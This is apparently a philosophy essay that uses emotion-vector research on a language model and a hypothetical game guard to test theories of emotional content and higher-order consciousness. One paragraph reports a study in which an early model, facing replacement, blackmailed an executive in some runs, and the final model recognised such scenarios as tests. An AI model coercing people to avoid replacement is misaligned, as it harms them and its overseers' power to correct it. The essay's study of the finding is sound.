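Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied emotions in a model that was acting for itself, at least in the sense of choosing what to do (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each word and subtracted the average for all the words. After some cleaning, this gave a vector for each emotion.

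These are vectors for emotions rather than appraisals, but they respond to evaluations of a situation. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose rises from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers. Only one digit has changed and the user still sounds cheerful, so the vector doesn't merely respond to frightening words.

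In the experiment closest to desirability, the model chose between 64 activities, two at a time. The researchers converted its choices across 4,032 pairs into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about that activity, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector.

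The researchers then steered the model on only half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation (*r* = 0.85). These results meet Harding's condition of use about as well as one could ask for these choices, though the model only said which activity it preferred and never carried one out.

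Steering also changed more consequential behaviour. In a fictional office, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased the blackmail rate, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. When "calm" was strongly suppressed, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing him. Sofroniew and colleagues used the early version because the final one was so good at recognising such scenarios as tests that it never blackmailed anyone.

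These results support the use theorist's view. The vectors respond to the right situations and affect choices in the right direction, and nobody specified their role in advance. A selection theorist can add that training produced them. But neither can claim that the vectors represent what is good or bad *for Claude*. The "desperate" vector is active when the assistant reasons its way towards blackmail, and also when it reads the executive's plea to keep his affair secret. The researchers found that the model uses much the same vectors for whichever character is speaking. They found no evidence of a lasting emotional state of the assistant's own, although the model might keep track of one by looking back at earlier text. They also say that the vectors don't imply subjective experience.

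The experiments don't test error detection in Bickhard's sense. The researchers added the vector throughout the blackmail runs, so the model had little opportunity to detect that its "desperation" was unfounded and discard it. One could instead insert a false value briefly and see whether the model later corrects for it. A model that did so would meet the requirement that the original guard fails, though it would still have nothing at stake.

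Egan could accept all of these results and still call "desperate" a gloss, and Shea could answer her as he does about brains. Emotion words are more useful for describing this model than for describing the guard, whose formula anybody can read. Nobody could have predicted the effect on blackmail from the raw activations, but that may only be because we understand so little of the computation.

### Who names the learned features

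McDermott's complaint about wishful names also applies to learned features, because researchers name those too. Tak and colleagues took the name "pleasantness" from a questionnaire. Sequeira and colleagues called a signal "novelty" and then looked for its counterpart in psychology. Sofroniew and colleagues named each vector after the word in the instruction that produced the stories. They also sorted the vectors into ten groups, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named.

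Removing the names would not change the experiments, just as it does not change the guard's behaviour. Still, these names could more easily be shown to be wrong than the guard's. If adding "calm" had made blackmail more common, that would have counted against the name. No comparable result could count against the name of the typed guard's −0.6, which was in place before anyone ran the program.

The risk is greater for names that rest on decoding alone. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations between activations and properties become more numerous as models grow. Harding mentions training a probe of the same design on random labels as a precaution. If that probe learns them, the design is powerful enough to memorise labels, and success with the real labels is little evidence about the model.

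Sofroniew and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers declined to call it a detector of hidden emotion.

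A feature can also pass the tests under a name that is too narrow. When a user asks about a contract he forgot to attach, the "surprised" vector peaks as the model points out that there is no file. The researchers suggest that the vector may respond to violated assumptions in general. The label "assumption violated" would fit this case as well as "surprised" does, but it doesn't name an emotion.

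## What higher-order theories of emotion need from first-order states

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious when its subject is suitably aware of being in it. Philosophers call this the transitivity principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* illustrates it with a driver who "comes to" after several miles of daydreaming. The driver must have seen the road to avoid crashing, but wasn't aware of seeing it.

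On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the person's awareness of it seems direct and is awareness of *oneself* as being in that state. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, give the example of someone who learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous. He now knows about his jealousy, but that may not make it conscious. The required awareness is usually an unconscious higher-order state, which would be conscious only if a further state represented it, so the theories don't need an endless series of such states.

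Suppose the guard's author adds a variable called "aware of anger" (*M*). A new rule sets *M* to 1 when anger exceeds 0.4 and to 0 otherwise. If *M* represents the guard as angry, it is a higher-order state. Theorists disagree about what first-order state, if any, must exist for *M* to represent.

### Rocks, livers and batteries

Alvin Goldman asked why awareness of a mental state should make that state conscious when awareness of a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. William Lycan replied to this "problem of the rock" that a perception is a mental state and a rock isn't, and only mental states can be conscious. His reply implies that an emotion program can't make a value such as −0.56 conscious by representing it unless that value is already a mental state.

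Weisberg and Rosenthal add that people can be aware of themselves as seeing or wanting something, but that it is hard to say what it would mean to be in a "rock state". Liver states are a harder case because people do have them, and a person can think "I am metabolising bilirubin" without making the process conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that liver states probably can't trigger the spontaneous, seemingly direct awareness that the principle requires, because we aren't built that way.

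This is plausible for people but doesn't help much with programs, because a programmer can connect a monitor to anything. The anger value can trigger *M* directly, but if the programmer added a variable called "aware of charge", the guard's battery level could trigger that just as directly. Few people would conclude that the battery level had become conscious. To exclude the battery level, a higher-order theorist has to go back to Lycan's answer, say that it isn't a mental state, and explain why the anger value is one.

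Higher-order theories can't define mental states as the ones that can become conscious, because that would be circular. They explain consciousness by the causal roles and contents of states, so they have to assume that a state can have these without already involving consciousness. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (Brown, Lau and LeDoux) defines first-order representations in its glossary as, generally, mental representations of the world or of one's situation in it. The guard's desirability value might qualify if it had the content that the guard's goal has suffered a setback. The five positions on content disagree about whether it does.

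### Theories that need an existing target

On relational versions of the theory, consciousness depends on a relation between two states, so both have to exist. Typically, a first-order state causes a thought that one is in that state. Rocco Gennaro argues that the theory was meant to explain what makes a first-order state conscious, so there must be a first-order state to explain. He also thinks it makes little sense for an unconscious thought to produce a conscious experience by itself. He treats the thought and its target as parts of one complex state. Uriah Kriegel holds a similar view, on which there is no conscious state if either part is missing.

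Some higher-order theories rely especially heavily on the first-order state's content. On Hakwan Lau's theory, a monitoring system tags a first-order state as a real perception rather than noise. Brown and colleagues classify this tag as a mere index, which doesn't repeat what the first-order state represents. Vincent Picciuto proposes that the higher-order part consists of a concept such as *experience* that "quotes" the first-order state, much as a sentence can quote a word. If −0.56 has no content, neither tagging it nor quoting it can give it any.

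An ordinary higher-order thought has more content of its own, because it represents its target as anger, pain or an experience of red. It can therefore misrepresent its target, and perhaps occur without one.

### Higher-order thoughts without a target

Weisberg and Rosenthal compare three people who each have the higher-order thought "I, myself, am seeing red". One is seeing red, one green, and one isn't in any visual state. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that all three have the same experience, because what an experience is like depends on how its subject is aware of it.

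When Tom opens the gate, anger is 0.53 and *M* is correctly set to 1. When the wind blows the gate open, anger is only 0.28, but a fault might still set *M* to 1. A fault might also set *M* to 1 on a quiet evening when the guard has appraised nothing. On David Rosenthal's view, if *M* were a suitable thought about being angry, it would seem to the guard that it was angry in all three situations.

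Rosenthal supports this with dental patients who feel pain although the relevant nerves no longer work. Their fear and the noise and vibration of the drill apparently lead them to think they are in pain. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may have vividly imagined pain, or their expectation may have caused a real first-order experience of it. In either case, they would have had a first-order state.

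Critics also find a contradiction here. If a conscious state is one we are aware of being in, and no such state exists, then nothing is there to be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that we can be aware of something that doesn't exist, as Macbeth is aware of a dagger. They accept that a person can be in a conscious state that doesn't exist, because they think consciousness is a matter of how our mental lives appear to us.

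Ned Block objects that pain is awful, and that it would be remarkable if merely thinking one is in pain were just as unpleasant and arousing. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that if someone seems to herself to be in pain, that is enough for conscious pain. This doesn't fully answer Block, who wants to know why seeming to be in pain should matter to her as pain does. In the guard, the false *M* on the quiet evening has none of anger's effects. The guard challenges nobody, because the rule for challenges depends on the anger value and not on *M*.

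There is better evidence for higher-order states that misrepresent their target than for ones that have no target. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change to an object. Weisberg and Rosenthal cite experiments in which people still seemed to see the old feature although their visual systems had registered the new one. They argue that awareness of a state that doesn't exist is a special case of this. But people in the experiments had a visual state to be wrong about, so someone who thinks higher-order states need a target can accept the results.

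### Fear with and without threat processing

Emotion researchers have a similar dispute. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define fear as the conscious feeling a person has when in danger. They distinguish it from the activity of *defensive survival circuits*, which detect threats and control reactions such as freezing. The best-known of these circuits centres on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain.

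The evidence for higher-order theories of emotion includes experiments with pictures of threats that people don't consciously see. The pictures activate the amygdala and produce bodily responses, but people report no fear, even when the experimenters ask them to attend to what they feel. Conversely, damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats without eliminating the feeling of fear.

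Suppose somebody finds a snake at their feet. On LeDoux and Brown's account, the feeling of fear arises roughly as follows:

- The visual cortex represents the snake, and the person's brain combines this with memories about snakes and the harm they can do. The result is still unconscious.
- A further state represents this combination, and the person becomes conscious that the situation is dangerous.
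- If the combination also includes information about the person, they experience the danger as danger *to them*. LeDoux and Brown think that there is no emotion without a self.
- A stored *fear schema*, containing what the person has learned about fear, helps to make the experience one of fear and not, say, panic. A racing heart can help to activate it.

The survival circuit works in parallel with this. It raises arousal, directs attention to the snake, and causes bodily changes that the brain registers. These effects change the feeling, but LeDoux and Brown don't think they are necessary for it. They predict that damage to such a circuit would "mute but not eliminate" fear, and they say nobody knows whether the remaining fear would feel different. Fear of death in general may not involve a survival circuit.

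Brain imaging gives the distinction some support. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* found that the amygdala and insula were among the regions most involved in predicting bodily reactions to threats, while several frontal regions were more closely related to people's reports of fear. The bodily reactions and the reports still correlated, and the researchers leave open whether the reports partly reflect a later interpretation of the bodily reaction.

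These findings suggest that one kind of first-order processing isn't necessary for fear. They don't show that people can feel fear without any first-order state, because a person with a damaged amygdala can still see the snake and remember that snakes bite. LeDoux and Brown do want to allow for experience without a sensory state, and they cite patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome who have vivid visual hallucinations despite severe damage to the visual cortex. But even in these patients, the higher-order state represents some earlier representation, which may be a memory or another higher-order state.

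This account requires less of the guard's first-order variables than OCC does. The value now called "anger" could be a signal that raises arousal and has no emotional label, since "anger" would name only the higher-order experience it contributes to. The theory is therefore compatible with the objection that the first-order number has nothing in common with human anger. But something in the guard would still have to represent the open gate, the threat to the goal, and the guard itself as the one affected.

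LeDoux and Brown also hold that emotions can't be unconscious and that people can't be mistaken about which emotion they feel. On their view, if *M* had the right content and the right place in such a system, the guard with *M* at 1 on a quiet evening would be angry rather than mistaken about being angry.

LeDoux's later work again gives the first-order state a more central place. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book of that name, quotes him describing a pre-conscious re-representation "that allows the first-order state to be experienced". But he still doesn't locate fear itself in the survival circuit. He argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that danger is universal but fear isn't, because fear is a personal experience that depends on schemas and culture.

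### Carruthers and availability

Peter Carruthers formerly held that a higher-order theory doesn't need a separate higher-order thought. He combined higher-order theory with consumer semantics, the view that a state's content depends partly on the processes that use it. On his theory, a percept of green is conscious if it is available to a mind-reading system, which can recognise mental states and apply concepts such as *experience*. Because that system can use the percept, the percept represents both green and the experience of green.

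Devices that help blind people see illustrate how a change in use might change content. A camera drives a pattern of gentle stimulation on the person's back or tongue. At first the person feels only tickling, but after practice moving the camera, they begin to experience objects at various places in front of them. The stimulation is the same as before, but the systems that plan and control action have learned to use it differently.

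For −0.56 to have this double content, the guard would need a process that could treat it as how things *seem*. It might register that the gate seems to have been opened, recall that the sensor has been unreliable lately, and send the guard to look. The value might then represent both a setback and a seeming setback. The guard with *M* doesn't do this, because *M* only registers that anger has passed a threshold.

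Carruthers's theory avoids the problem of missing targets because a single state has both the first-order and the higher-order content. The first-order content is indispensable, since nothing can represent a *seeming* setback without representing a setback. The theory works only if how a state is used affects its content, so anyone who thinks content depends only on a state's normal causes has to reject it.

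Rosenthal objected that being disposed to have a thought about a state doesn't make anyone aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer based on Daniel Dennett's example that we can know wild zebras don't wear overcoats even if we have never considered the matter. The example shows that some knowledge is dispositional, but it's less clear that a feeling could be.

By 2017, Carruthers had given up all higher-order theories for a first-order one, which he thinks can explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states without any higher-order state. On theories of this general kind, a state is conscious if it has finely detailed content that is available to guide thought and action. These theories don't need a first-order state for a higher-order state to represent, but they rely even more on first-order content to explain consciousness. The guard would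 do badly by this standard, because its rule for challenges treats −0.31 and −0.9 alike.

### What the guard could offer as a target

If a relational theory is right and *M* can represent the guard's first-order states, what *M* could be about depends on how those states get their content.

If the variables are only labels, *M* tracks a number with no content, and it no more makes the guard's state conscious than thinking about a rock makes the rock conscious. On Egan's view, even people's states have cognitive content only in a gloss. If such content made a state a suitable target, whether a sentry's fear was conscious would depend partly on somebody's explanatory interests. A higher-order theorist who agreed with Egan would presumably look for another mark of the mental, such as causal role.

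A designer can supply a target by giving −0.56 the job of registering setbacks. But the accidental copy of the guard has no target until a programmer puts it to use. If a target were all the copy lacked, it would become conscious at that moment without any change inside it. A theorist can avoid this odd result by requiring content that doesn't depend on a designer, but then neither guard has a suitable target.

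If the process that uses a state determines its content, the computed guard has something that looks like an appraisal, while the typed guard has a state that represents only that somebody has opened the gate. A higher-order state that represented the typed guard as judging the event to be a setback would then be mistaken, even if every part of the program worked, because the guard's first-order state would not be an appraisal.

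If a variable's present role determines its content, the guard with the sign error is pleased by an open gate. If the author gave it a variable called "aware of pleasure", that variable would be accurate when Tom walked in, even though the author would regard the pleasure as a bug.

On the view of a theorist who thinks content requires an agent to have its own norms, the original guard has no first-order state with content for a higher-order state to be about. The self-correcting guard checks a prediction at dawn, and a higher-order state could perhaps be about that prediction, but the prediction is an expectation about a gate, not an emotion. If content also requires the agent to have something to lose, the self-correcting guard has no suitable first-order state either.

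### Content without a mind

Even if −0.56 has content, it may not be a mental state in the sense that the reply to the rock requires. Shea excludes conscious states from his theory, along with states whose content depends on giving reasons, on justifying beliefs, or on a language-like structure. Ordinary beliefs and desires have such features, so his theory doesn't cover them. He calls the remaining states "subpersonal". Although he uses "mental" broadly enough to include unconscious processing, he doesn't claim that everything with content has a mind.

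Shea's examples suggest otherwise. One is a thermostat that senses sunlight and heat and controls a radiator and an air vent. Shea thinks it may well represent the temperature, though saying so explains little more than a description of its parts would. Another is a plant that detects nightfall by temperature and light and closes its flowers. Its internal processes could represent the time of day and direct the flowers to close. He also thinks the immune system probably represents some of the threats it detects.

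The immune system makes the liver objection harder to answer. Suppose some state of the immune system represents an infection, and a person could somehow be directly and spontaneously aware of being in that state. The state would have content and the awareness would be of the right kind, but it's doubtful that the state would become a conscious mental state. If it wouldn't, a state must have more than content to be a suitable target of higher-order awareness.

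When higher-order theorists explain experiences, they often also require the target state to have a certain sort of content, such as the fine-grained content of perception, or to play the causal role of a sensation or emotion. They could further require it to belong to a mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires. The guard's −0.56 would fail that requirement even on Shea's fairly generous account of representation, because the guard has little else that would count as a mind.

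### The same problem one level up

This is also a problem for Rosenthal's view, which requires the higher-order state to have content even though its target need not exist. *M* is another number set by a hand-written rule, and its name, "aware of anger", is no better evidence of content than "desirability" was.

*M* would also have to represent the guard as being in a certain state, and that state as anger. But the rule only compares one number with 0.4. If the author connected *M* to the battery by mistake, the rule would work as before, and only the name would still connect *M* with anger.

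All five positions on content apply to *M*. If the author gave it the job of registering anger, its content would depend on the author. On a use-based theory, *M* needs a role in what the guard does. If it only makes the guard shout "I'm furious!", its content is mainly for the player. Suppose instead that the guard uses *M* to calm itself, by waiting ten seconds before challenging anyone whenever *M* is 1. *M* then has a user inside the guard, and waiting helps only if the guard really is angry.

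This last case suggests that a theory can allow a target to be missing on one occasion, but still needs real targets on the occasions that gave *M* its meaning. If *M* means "I am angry" because its user has normally needed anger to be there, then *M* can be false on a quiet evening only because anger was there on other evenings. Similarly, Macbeth could hardly have seemed to see a dagger if he had no idea what daggers were.

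An agent might acquire a concept of anger without ever being angry, just as people who have never seen a snow leopard can think about one because they have learned about snow leopards from others. The agent might then wrongly apply the concept to itself. But this takes much more than a variable that somebody has named, and the concept would get its content from someone else's anger.

Higher-order states are usually unconscious, which prevents an endless series of *conscious* states, but an unconscious state still needs content. The question of where that content comes from also applies to LeDoux and Brown's fear schema. A person learns in childhood what fear involves, whereas a programmer could type "threat nearby, heart racing" into a table and call the table a fear schema.

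### A design with only first-order states

In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2025) designs a controller that uses emotion-like states to choose actions. He deliberately omits the higher level by requiring that the controller have no metarepresentation, meaning no representation of its own internal states. This is one of the constraints he uses to reduce the risk of consciousness by leaving out features that major theories associate with it, though he doesn't claim that this would rule consciousness out.

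His controller gets its affect, such as how good or bad a situation is for it, from two sources. An unmet need generates one value, and memories of similar situations supply another. The controller combines the two values and chooses a general policy, such as fleeing, which it turns into a particular movement. Afterwards it checks whether its needs are better met, and stores the situation, the affect and the outcome. The memories influence it only as a sort of hunch, because it can't inspect the episodes they came from.

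Borotschnig says that his definition should exclude a variable arbitrarily named "fear". The values in his design have a better claim to content than the typed guard's −0.6, because they depend on the system's needs, they affect its choices, and later outcomes influence how it appraises similar situations. They still wouldn't be conscious on a relational theory, because no higher-order state represents them. A theorist who dropped the target requirement would agree, since the design is supposed to leave out the higher-order state.

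The system may report "fear = 0.8" to people without breaking the rule, provided the report never feeds back into its memory, learning or choice of action. Borotschnig treats any such feedback as a possible violation. The feedback would give the report a use inside the system, which is what several theories require for the report to represent fear for the system.

Even without this feedback, the design may not exclude metarepresentation. The system stores its affect from before and after each action and uses both in later decisions. One could read these stored values as representations of earlier internal states, or just as first-order information about how good or bad the situations were. If carrying information about an internal state were enough for metarepresentation, the rule would be almost impossible to follow, because most states in a controller carry information about other states.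 An engineer who wants to check compliance therefore needs a theory of what makes one stored value *about* another.
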